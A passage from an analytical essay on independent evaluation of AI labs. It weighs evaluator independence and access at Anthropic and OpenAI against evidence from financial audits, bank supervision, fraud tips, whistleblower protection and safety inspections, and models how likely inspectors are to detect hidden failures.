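Gyges objects that Anthropic can tell METR to leave, as a bank can't do with its supervisors, and that METR's staff know this. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could instead have given an established auditor enforceable powers. An evaluator who fears losing access may phrase a finding gently or avoid asking for an awkward document. The lab then has some control over both access and recognition, in the terms used earlier.

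The best reply is that throwing out a known evaluator would be public and embarrassing. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These pressures make a sudden expulsion less likely, but they do little to prevent a lab from slowly narrowing access. Publishing every refused request, as Transluce plans to do, makes the narrowing visible but doesn't reverse it.

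Gyges considers METR's lack of independence the more serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some lab staff. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also objects to the free tokens, which are worth money even if METR would never resell them.

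The financial ties are less direct. The main backers of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, invested in Anthropic. Coefficient also once funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

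METR's published work counts against the claim that these ties make it harmless to the company. It called the February report's argument inadequate and the August report's wording an understatement, and the company welcomed neither finding. But these findings only partly test METR's independence, because saying that a company's models are improving faster than it admitted may alarm regulators but can also impress investors. A finding that senior managers had hidden a skipped safety test would be more damaging, and nobody outside knows how METR would handle one.

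Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Evaluators could also be required to disclose friendships and former jobs. A second team with different funders could repeat part of the work, which would also help because people from the same small community may share the same blind spots.

### Narrow access at OpenAI

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mostly to the assessors' limited access. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to use that route.

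OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. These are reasonable points about a pilot, and giving outsiders free access to a company's systems also creates security risks.

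Apollo is less satisfied. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already judged the terms too weak for its evaluation to be credible. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warn that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

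More time can't make up for a narrow scope, because access caps the probability of detection. If there is a 30 percent chance that a failure lies within what a team may examine, the team has at most a 30 percent chance of finding it, even with 1,000 person-weeks. The 27-person-week search described earlier, with 80 percent access, had a 33 percent chance of detection even at the lowest rate of finds. The narrow team can still give a better answer about the part it examines, which may be all it was asked to do.

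### Familiarity

Evaluators who spend months with the same engineers may come to like them, accept their explanations and stop noticing practices that would have seemed odd in the first week. A long stay may therefore make evaluators more likely to examine the item that contains a fault, but gradually less likely to recognize the fault when they see it.

Regulators deal with this by rotating inspectors. The NRC generally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. But inspectors who are new to a site don't know where to look. According to the 2012 press reports, the New York Fed had replaced nearly all of its roughly 40 examiners at JPMorgan in mid-2011, partly to prevent cosy relationships. The new team was still learning about the bank when one of its trading units ran up losses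 that eventually reached about $6 billion.

If a new evaluator needs six weeks to learn a lab's systems, replacing all six members of a team once a year uses 36 of the team's 312 person-weeks, or 12 percent. Replacing them every six months uses 23 percent. A lab could instead replace one evaluator every two months, so that the team always has both newcomers who find the lab unfamiliar and people who know where it keeps its records. This would take the same 36 person-weeks a year as replacing everyone at once.

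## Whether longer financial audits find more, and how much tips find instead

The four views disagree about how to plan an inspection, but all assume that inspectors who put in more effort find more failures. Nobody has tested that assumption at an AI lab, but accountants and bank supervisors have recorded their hours and visits for decades, and researchers have compared those records with what later went wrong. Sceptics of inspection point to other records, which suggest that wrongdoing is mostly discovered because an insider reports it.

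### Why longer audits can look worse

Simply comparing audit hours with later errors makes longer audits look less effective than they are, because auditors spend more time on the companies they worry about. Suppose that before the audit, 20 percent of a firm's risky clients have a serious misstatement in their accounts, compared with 4 percent of its safe clients. The firm spends 2,000 hours on each risky client and catches three-quarters of the misstatements, but spends 1,000 hours on each safe client and catches half. Afterwards, 5 percent of the risky clients and 2 percent of the safe ones still have misstated accounts.

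To measure what audit hours achieve, researchers have to compare companies that were equally risky before the audit. Misstatements are two and a half times as common after the firm's long audits as after its short ones, because the long audits go to riskier clients. If the firm cut those audits to 1,000 hours, the share of risky clients with false accounts would double to 10 percent.

### Audit hours, fees and restatements

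The most direct evidence comes from Greece. In *Audit effort and earnings management*, Caramanis and Lennox (2008) used the hours auditors worked on 9,738 audits between 1994 and 2002. They looked for signs that managers had made the accounts look better than they should, mainly in accruals, which are income and costs recorded before the cash moves. An accrual is abnormal if the company's circumstances don't explain it, and a large positive abnormal accrual suggests inflated profits.

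Where auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to adjust their reported earnings up to zero or just above it. These results held after Caramanis and Lennox accounted for how hours and earnings management can influence each other.

An Italian study, *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours*, also found lower abnormal accruals where auditors worked longer. The link weakened after Italy adopted international accounting standards, even though audit hours went up, possibly because the new standards required more judgement, which made it harder for auditors to challenge a manager's figures. An AI lab's safety decisions involve at least as much judgement, and the inspector has fewer written standards to cite.

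Abnormal accruals are only a symptom, and many are legal. A restatement is stronger evidence of a missed failure, because the company has had to correct accounts its auditor had approved. Studies of restatements mostly use fees as a stand-in for hours. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For* (2018) describes the evidence as mixed, with one study linking unusually high fees to fewer restatements and another linking them to more.

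*Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements* (Lobo and Zhao, 2013) found that more audit effort went with fewer restatements of annual reports. Lobo and Zhao argued that earlier research had made audit effort look less useful than it was, because it allowed too little for auditors working harder on risky clients and counted corrections to quarterly reports, which auditors don't audit. They left out the quarterly corrections and adjusted for risk by taking into account whether each company had also misstated the previous year's accounts.

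Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2021), in *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk*, showed that this allowance for risk can produce the result by itself. In their example, two companies begin misstating their accounts in 2004. Company A discovers the error in 2006. Its auditor charges more that year for the extra work and the newly visible risk, and the 2006 accounts are correct. Company B doesn't discover its error until 2007, so in 2006 its fee stays low and its accounts are still wrong. Comparing the two companies in 2006 therefore links the higher fee to correct accounts, although the fee did nothing to uncover the error.

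To check this, Moon and colleagues simulated 1,000 companies over 20 years. Half had good auditors, who let a new misstatement through in 5 percent of years, and half had bad auditors, who let one through in 15 percent. In one version the good auditors charged less, so higher fees should have gone with more restatements. But when Moon and colleagues added Lobo and Zhao's allowance for risk, higher fees appeared to prevent restatements.

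Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on 48,738 annual accounts from 2004 to 2017. Without the allowance, there was no significant link between fees and restatements. With it, there was a significant negative link, but only among the 11 percent of cases in which the company had also misstated its accounts the previous year. In the other 89 percent, the link was close to zero.

The fee studies don't show that more expensive audits find more, but they don't rule out that longer audits do, because a fee covers the auditor's hourly rate and a charge for risk as well as the time spent. The hours recorded for Greek audits are a much better measure of effort, and they suggest that longer audits help, though the measure of failure there is weaker.

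In 46 percent of restatements, the misstatement ran through at least two years of audited accounts, and in 20 percent it ran through at least three. Qualified auditors can therefore pass the same false figure several years in a row. These shares don't measure how likely an audit is to miss an error, because an error that an auditor catches before publication never becomes a restatement.

Repeated audits by the same firm may even delay discovery. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that misstatements took longer to come to light the longer an audit firm had served a client. This supports the worry that evaluators who stay inside a lab for years become too familiar with it.

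### Supervisors' hours and examination dates

Bank supervisors also spend more time on risky and complicated banks, but researchers have used chance differences in geography and law to separate the effect of supervision from the effect of risk.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares banks across the twelve districts of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in their district, even if those banks would be unremarkable in another district. An earlier version of the study, summarised by Liberty Street Economics (2016), estimated that a bank among the five largest in its district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than a bank of similar size that was not in its district's top five.

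Hirtle and colleagues matched each of these top-ranked banks with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Troubled loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of the top-ranked banks' lending, and their earnings were steadier. The results imply that 20 percent more supervisory hours is associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings. That reduction in volatility protects a bank against failure about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

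The matching can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a bank that dominates its district may face less competition and so have less reason to take risks. Hirtle and colleagues also can't tell which part of the supervisors' work caused the difference.

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied how often banks are examined, not how many hours each examination takes. American law requires examiners to visit most banks at least every 12 months, but allows 18 months for a sound bank whose assets fall below a set limit. Two nearly identical banks on either side of that limit can therefore have different schedules. The limit rose from $250 million to $500 million in 2006, so some banks moved from the 12-month schedule to the 18-month one without changing themselves.

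Using data from 1994 to 2012, Rezende and Wu estimated that shortening the gap between examinations by 100 days cut the share of loans in trouble by 0.64 percentage points. The average share was only about 1 percent, so the effect is very large. The return on shareholders' equity rose by 1.68 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12 percent. In *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* (2012), Bill Emmons of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis objected that the title was too broad, because the evidence covers small American banks and can't be extended to large ones or to other countries.

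Cuts in supervision have had the opposite effect. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied institutions whose supervision was reduced for reasons unrelated to their own condition. These institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and became more likely to fail. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examined an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance of banks. The affected banks manipulated their earnings more, and they appeared to spend more on internal audits to make up for the lost scrutiny.

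The bank studies are stronger evidence that more effort helps than the audit studies are, but they measure how healthy the banks were, not how many hidden problems the examiners found. Some of the benefit may come from advice, or from managers behaving better because they are being watched. Bank supervisors can also fine a bank or restrict its growth, whereas an evaluator at an AI lab can at most publish an unwelcome report, so the same number of extra hours would probably change a lab's behaviour less.

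### Finding a problem without fixing it

Supervisors are good at recognising banks that are about to fail, but less good at identifying those that will fail several years later. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) tested how well supervisors' confidential ratings predict failure. It used a score equal to the probability that a bank that later failed was ranked as riskier beforehand than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The ratings scored 0.96 for failures within a year, but only 0.66 for failures four to five years away, which was worse than a forecast from the banks' published accounts (0.78).

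Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and concluded in April that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. On the day it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. Longer examinations might have produced more findings, but the 31 that supervisors already had were not enough to save the bank.

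Part of the explanation may be that examiners fear being wrong. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), which draws on conversations with supervisors, describes examiners who delayed a downgrade for several quarters even when a bank was clearly in poor condition. They expected the bank's managers, and perhaps their own superiors, to challenge any downgrade that lacked overwhelming evidence.

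Delay is harmful because supervisors can make a difference when they act. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, banks that received a lower rating for liquidity or market risk later held a smaller share of long-dated securities, the kind of asset that hurt Silicon Valley Bank. But examiners in 2021 and 2022 were no more likely to give those lower ratings to banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits, so they also seem to have missed part of the danger.

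State and federal examiners take turns examining banks, and federal examiners are tougher. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to measure the effect of strictness, because chance largely determined which kind of examiner a bank had as the 2008 financial crisis began. Among banks that failed, strict treatment brought closure about 430 days sooner and reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund by about 9 percent of the bank's assets. It also made banks lend less.

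For an AI lab, the time that matters therefore runs from the start of a failure to its correction. Suppose inspectors at the example lab find a skipped safety test one week after it was due, with the release three weeks away. If they spend two weeks checking their evidence and the lab's managers dispute the finding for another two, the lab will release the model before the failure is corrected. An extra inspector might shorten those four weeks by a few days, but a rule that the release must wait until somebody has resolved the finding would prevent the early release.

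### How fraud comes to light

The sceptics' preferred evidence comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The table shows some of the ways these frauds were first detected.

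| First detected by | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43 percent | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15 percent | 12 months |
| Management review | 13 percent | 12 months |
| Accident | 4 percent | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3 percent | 7 months |
| External audit | 2 percent | 18 months |

Tips exposed about twenty times as many frauds as external audits did, and twice as many frauds were discovered by accident as by external audit. More than half of the tips came from employees. External audits found few frauds even where they were common. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 88 percent of the organisations had an external audit, but the share of frauds that external auditors found first rounds to zero.

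Another reason to rely on insiders is that an inspector samples records other people wrote, while an employee may have been in the room when somebody decided to falsify them. Employees are also there all year and know which explanations are nonsense, and an inspector spends no time or money on them until they have something to report. Organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud detected it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. This argument implies that a lab or regulator with money for another 50 person-weeks of inspection should spend it on making it safe for staff to speak.

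However, the ACFE's method limits the conclusions its figures can support. The ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it kept only completed cases in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. The figures therefore leave out frauds that nobody found, frauds that the prospect of an audit deterred, and errors that auditors corrected before anyone called in an investigator. Requiring the examiner to be reasonably sure of the culprit may also favour tips, since people who report a fraud often name somebody. Most of the examiners worked in-house, and only 2 percent were external auditors by profession.

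It's also a little unfair to judge external auditors by these cases, because the median loss of $104,000 is far too small to be material in a large company's accounts.

Insiders seem to be much slower to expose fraud by owners and executives than fraud by ordinary employees. The ACFE also found that frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, while those by owners and executives lasted 23. False financial statements, which are probably the closest match to a lab's false safety claims, lasted 24.

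### The frauds nobody finds

The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 made it possible to estimate how many frauds stay hidden. Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms until its work for the energy company Enron destroyed it. All its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the books they inherited. Investors, regulators and journalists were also suspicious of these companies.

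The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used this episode in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). They reasoned that if Andersen's former clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud that came to light among them must be fraud that normally stays hidden. With invented figures, suppose that the scrutiny exposes fraud at 9 in 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3 in 100 other companies. If the former clients have no secrets left, the true rate is 9 in 100 everywhere, and ordinary scrutiny finds a third of it:

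share normally detected = 3/9 = 1/3

They estimated the same share, one-third, from the real data. This is an upper limit, because the former clients may have kept some secrets even then. They estimated that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent. The estimate would be too pessimistic if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest.

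Tips account for 43 percent of the frauds discovered in the ACFE's data. If two-thirds of the kind of fraud the ACFE studies also stayed hidden, tips would expose about 14 percent of all such frauds, internal audits 5 percent and external audits less than 1 percent. These figures are rough because the two studies cover different frauds.

The Andersen episode is also some of the best evidence that more scrutiny finds more fraud. Before 2002, tips, audits and regulators had all failed to expose frauds that came out once people looked harder. The extra scrutiny combined longer work, new auditors and a strong motive to find fault, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

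### Tips at an AI lab

How much an AI lab's staff can reveal depends on how many of them know about the failure. If m people know, and each has an independent chance r of reporting it in time, then

chance of at least one tip = 1 − (1 − r)^m

The table uses invented values of r, and the numbers of people are guesses about the example lab.

| Failure | People who know | Chance of a tip if r is 5 percent | Chance of a tip if r is 1 percent |
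|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden capability that nobody has noticed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undisclosed training change by a small team | 3 | 14 percent | 3 percent |
| Skipped evaluation before a release | 20 | 64 percent | 18 percent |

Tips can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody at the lab has discovered. They are much more promising for a skipped evaluation, because the testers, their managers and the people who approve the release may all notice that a result is missing. But the formula probably overstates the chance of a tip. Colleagues share the same loyalties and fears, and each may assume that somebody else will speak, which makes it more likely that all twenty stay silent.

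AI labs also lack some of the people who report fraud in the ACFE's cases. Customers and vendors supplied almost a third of the tips, usually because they deal with the organisation's money directly, but a lab's customers can't see whether it ran a biology test. The organisation in an ACFE case is also the victim, so its managers generally want to hear about the fraud. A lab that skips a test to release a model early stands to gain from skipping it.

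Tips can also be slow. A failure at the example lab that went undetected for 12 months, as the typical fraud in the ACFE's data does, would last through a dozen releases.

When tips arrive, they make inspection much faster. Suppose one of the lab's 400 training-change records is false. An inspector who reads 20 a week in random order needs about 10 person-weeks on average to reach it. If an engineer tells the inspector which project to look at, and that project has 10 records, the inspector can read them all in half a week. Somebody with access still has to check the tip, so staff who talk and inspectors who can open the files are each more useful when the lab has both.

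### Legal protection and the OpenAI dismissals

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some potential whistleblowers. Developers may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report, with reasonable cause, a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so skipping a test promised in the framework would probably count as a breach.

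The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer on a training team may not count as a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law also protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. In Europe, the AI Act extends the European Union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

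Staff who deal with evaluators can be in an uncertain position, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. The company dismissed three members of its safety organisation, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

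OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that, in a statement on 9 October, the company said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the details.

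The three dismissed researchers believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason, given verbally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when Wang asked. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press, and said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

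Outsiders can't settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company that opens its systems to evaluators does need confidentiality rules it can enforce. But whoever is right, if employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, the cautious ones will avoid all of them.

That could require a lot of inspection time. In the table's example of a skipped evaluation, a fall in r from 5 to 1 percent lowers the chance of a tip from 64 to 18 percent. Inspectors searching at random with 80 percent access, as in the earlier model, would need about 12 person-weeks to restore the original chance of detection if their find rate λ is 0.1 per person-week. They would need about 60 if λ is 0.02, which is more than twice the size of METR's assessment at Anthropic.

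The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors in November. However, Apollo's terms still make it hard for a worried employee to approach its evaluators privately.

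## Whether the inspector, timing and notice matter more than hours: evidence from safety inspections

Studies of auditors and bank examiners mostly measure effort in hours, fees or visits. Safety inspection reports usually record the inspector, the date and each violation, and the same inspector visits many sites. Researchers can therefore compare similar visits to study how much the result depends on the inspector, the time of day, how much notice the site had and who paid for the inspection.

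### Differences between inspectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to check that drug factories follow good manufacturing practice. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson analysed more than 14,000 inspections, carried out over 14 years by more than 700 investigators at about 3,700 factories. At comparable factories, some investigators were 30 percent more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20 percent less likely. Training and experience explained part of the difference. Large differences remained after adjusting for the FDA sending certain investigators to certain kinds of factory.

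Two investigators may see the same dirty vat and disagree about whether to punish it, so these figures reflect both strictness and the ability to recognise a fault. Suppose the whole difference came from recognition, and that at the example lab the median inspector has a recognition rate q of 0.5, the best 0.65 and the worst 0.4. If 5 of 400 records are false, the best inspector has about an 82 percent chance of finding at least one of them by reading 181 records, and the worst has 63 percent. To match the best inspector's chance, the worst would have to read about 294 records, which takes 15 person-weeks instead of 9.

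Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025) found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that American nuclear plants far from the regulator's regional offices tend to get less experienced inspectors. They also found a link between inspectors' experience and plant staff's scores in emergency training, but the effect is small (0.3 percentage points for a doubling of experience), and two versions of the abstract report it in opposite directions.

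### Estimating violations that nobody recorded

A plant with few recorded violations may be safe, or it may have had a poor inspector. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate these explanations using more than 1,000 inspections by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The method, now known as detection controlled estimation, treats each report as the product of two hidden steps. First, violations occur at the plant, with an average number v that depends on the plant. Then the inspector notices each one with probability q, which depends on the inspector. If the violations are independent of each other, the average number on record is

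recorded violations = v × q

and the average number missed is v(1 − q). The difficulty is that the reports show only the product. The method gets further by comparing inspectors who visit several plants with plants that receive several inspectors. The figures in this table are invented averages over many visits.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | 6 recorded | 3 recorded |
| Inspector 2 | 4 recorded | 2 recorded |

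Inspector 2 records two-thirds as many violations as inspector 1 at both plants, so inspector 2's q is two-thirds as high. Both inspectors record twice as many violations at plant A as at plant B, so plant A has twice as many. But the table doesn't show how many violations there are. Plant A could have 6, all of which inspector 1 notices, or it could have 10, of which inspector 1 notices 60 percent and inspector 2 40 percent.

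To settle the level, the researcher has to assume a shape for q. A common choice is an S-shaped curve that rises with factors such as experience and flattens as it approaches 1. A computer then searches for the curve and the values of v that make the reports most likely. If inspectors with 5, 10 and 15 years' experience record 4, 6 and 6.2 violations at similar plants, the flattening suggests that the most experienced inspectors miss very few violations.

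This is the weakest step in the method, because the counts would flatten the same way if experience stopped helping at a q of 0.6. The data can show that some inspectors miss more than others, but the estimate of what the best inspectors miss comes largely from the assumed curve.

Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. An inspector may record a fault in June that another inspector missed in March, and the June record is then evidence about the March inspection. Feinstein then examined how the estimates of undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences at the plants, a useful check because it doesn't rely only on the inspectors' own findings. According to Macher and colleagues, Feinstein found substantial differences between individual inspectors, both at the NRC and in a later study of workplace safety inspections.

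### What two teams find in common

A simpler way to estimate missed faults is to have two teams inspect the same material without talking to each other. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all faults. If its 10 finds are half the total, the total is 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

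Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so they probably missed 4. The overlap also gives detection rates of 60 percent for the first team and 50 percent for the second. Statisticians call this the proofreader problem. *Inspections with Unknown Detection Probabilities* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1983) describes it for a batch of goods in which several inspectors check every item and each has a different, unknown chance of noticing a defect.

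Chance can change the estimate a lot when the numbers are this small. If the teams had found 8 faults in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 15, of which they would already have found 14. With 4 in common, it would be 30.

Shared blind spots distort the estimate more, and they always lower it. Suppose there are really 30 faults, and neither team can recognise 10 of them. Those 10 appear on neither list and don't change the overlap, so the estimate is still 20. That implies the teams missed 4 faults, when they actually missed 14.

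The estimate is also too low when some faults are merely harder to see than others. Suppose there are 20 easy faults, which each team finds 90 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10 percent of the time. Each team finds about 20 faults, and about 16.4 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of 24.4, which implies that the teams together missed fewer than one fault, when they actually missed more than 16. An inspector could easily mistake the strong agreement between the two lists for thoroughness.

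Nuclear plants provide examples of blind spots. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes a photograph, taken in spring 2000, of rusty streams running down the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Staff examined the evidence, but the owner assumed that water was leaking from above and restarted the reactor. In 2002 workers found that corrosive cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid. In another of the advocacy group's cases, one type of probe couldn't detect angled cracks, so a second team with the same probe would have missed them too.

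Teams with different habits and employers are more likely to have different blind spots. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* says the campaign group Public Citizen compared the NRC's public reports with secret ones by an industry body that inspected the same plants. The industry inspectors had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public. The NRC's inspectors may still have seen these problems and left them out of the public reports, so an overlap estimate requires comparing everything each team noticed.

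At an AI lab, two teams could separately review the same sample of training changes and then compare their findings. Teams from the same small professional community would probably agree too much, so it would be safer to treat their estimate as a minimum.

### Tired inspectors and familiar ones

Restaurant inspectors visit several kitchens in a day, so researchers can compare an inspector's first visit with later ones. An early version of Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* used 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and in counties in Illinois and New Jersey. Due dates and travel distances largely determined which kitchens the inspectors visited, so they had limited control over their schedules. Inspectors needed evidence for every violation they cited, so Ibanez and Toffel treated lower counts as missed violations, not as fewer false alarms.

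According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, inspectors cited 3.2 percent fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. By the sixth visit, an inspector would cite about 15 percent fewer violations than on the first, though few inspectors made that many visits in a day, since the sample averages fewer than two inspections per inspector per day. Inspectors also cited 5.1 percent fewer violations when a visit risked running past the end of their usual shift.

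Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a kitchen with poor or worsening compliance, perhaps because that visit made them more alert. Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if this alertness doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Managers can change schedules fairly easily, but nobody knows how to double inspectors' alertness.

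An inspector's familiarity with a site may matter more than fatigue. Using Florida records from 2003 to 2010, Jin and Lee (2014) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27 percent more violations than those who had been there before. That figure is not adjusted for differences between restaurants, but Jin and Lee ruled out two explanations for the gap: that returning inspectors had come to serve the restaurants' interests, and that the choice of when to rotate inspectors produced it.

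The gap is much smaller in a study that compares different audits of the same site. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. Teams that included someone from an earlier audit of the same factory reported 4 percent fewer.

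Teams with more experience and training reported more violations. Each additional course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. The number reported also rose with the longest-serving member's years at the company, but by less each year. The published coefficients imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years' service reported roughly 20 percent more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year, and that the increase levelled off at around nine years. Teams of men reported 6 percent fewer violations than teams of women and 7 percent fewer than mixed teams. Short and colleagues suggest that women, who probably made up most of the workforce in many of these factories, may have spoken more openly to female auditors.

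These results come from business records, not an experiment. The company told Short and colleagues that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes serious bias less likely but doesn't exclude it. Nobody knew the true number of violations either. Compared with a factory's first audit, the second found about 0.9 fewer violations, the third 2.2 fewer and the fourth 2.8 fewer. The factories may have improved, or their managers may have learned what auditors look for. An inspector who finds fewer problems at an AI lab each year will face the same ambiguity.

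### Announced and unannounced hospital visits

Game theory predicts that surprise inspections help when people can hide a failure before a visit. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested this in Denmark in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigning 12 public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. A doctor and a nurse spent two days at each hospital checking departments against 113 indicators, and met the managers on the third day.

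The researchers gave all 23 hospitals a date for the meeting with managers, so every hospital expected the inspectors just before the meeting. At the 12 hospitals in the unannounced group, the inspectors came about three months early. Hospitals therefore couldn't tell in advance which group they were in.

Announcing a visit in advance made little difference to how often inspectors found failures. They recorded a failure to comply fully in 4.0 percent of checks on unannounced visits and 3.5 percent on announced ones. The adjusted difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.54).

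The trial is weaker evidence against the value of surprise visits than its 16,202 measurements suggest. Ehlers and colleagues had planned for a correlation of 0.01 between measurements from the same hospital, but the actual correlation was 0.11. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the measurements therefore carry about as much information as 207 independent ones, instead of the roughly 2,000 that the plan implied. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 percentage points fewer failures on unannounced visits to 2.5 points more. The base failure rate was 3.5 percent, so the trial can't rule out that surprise reveals 70 percent more failures.

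The hospitals also had little reason to hide anything. The organisers had agreed that the results would stay private and not affect accreditation, so managers who expected a visit gained nothing by preparing for it. Many staff already resented accreditation, and according to *Attitudes towards accreditation among hospital employees in Denmark* (2017), negative attitudes led the government to abolish it for hospitals in 2015. The trial therefore shows that surprise adds little when nobody is trying to deceive the inspector, but an AI lab that stands to lose a product launch has a reason to hide problems.

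Other evidence on notice is thin. In the factory audits, auditors found 0.2 more violations on unannounced visits than on announced ones, a rise of about 3 percent that may be due to chance (p = 0.15). Ehlers and colleagues describe an Australian pilot in which more organisations would have failed at short notice than in their previous survey. They also describe mixed findings from the United States after its main hospital accreditor began unannounced visits in 2006.

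### Who pays the auditor and who chooses the site

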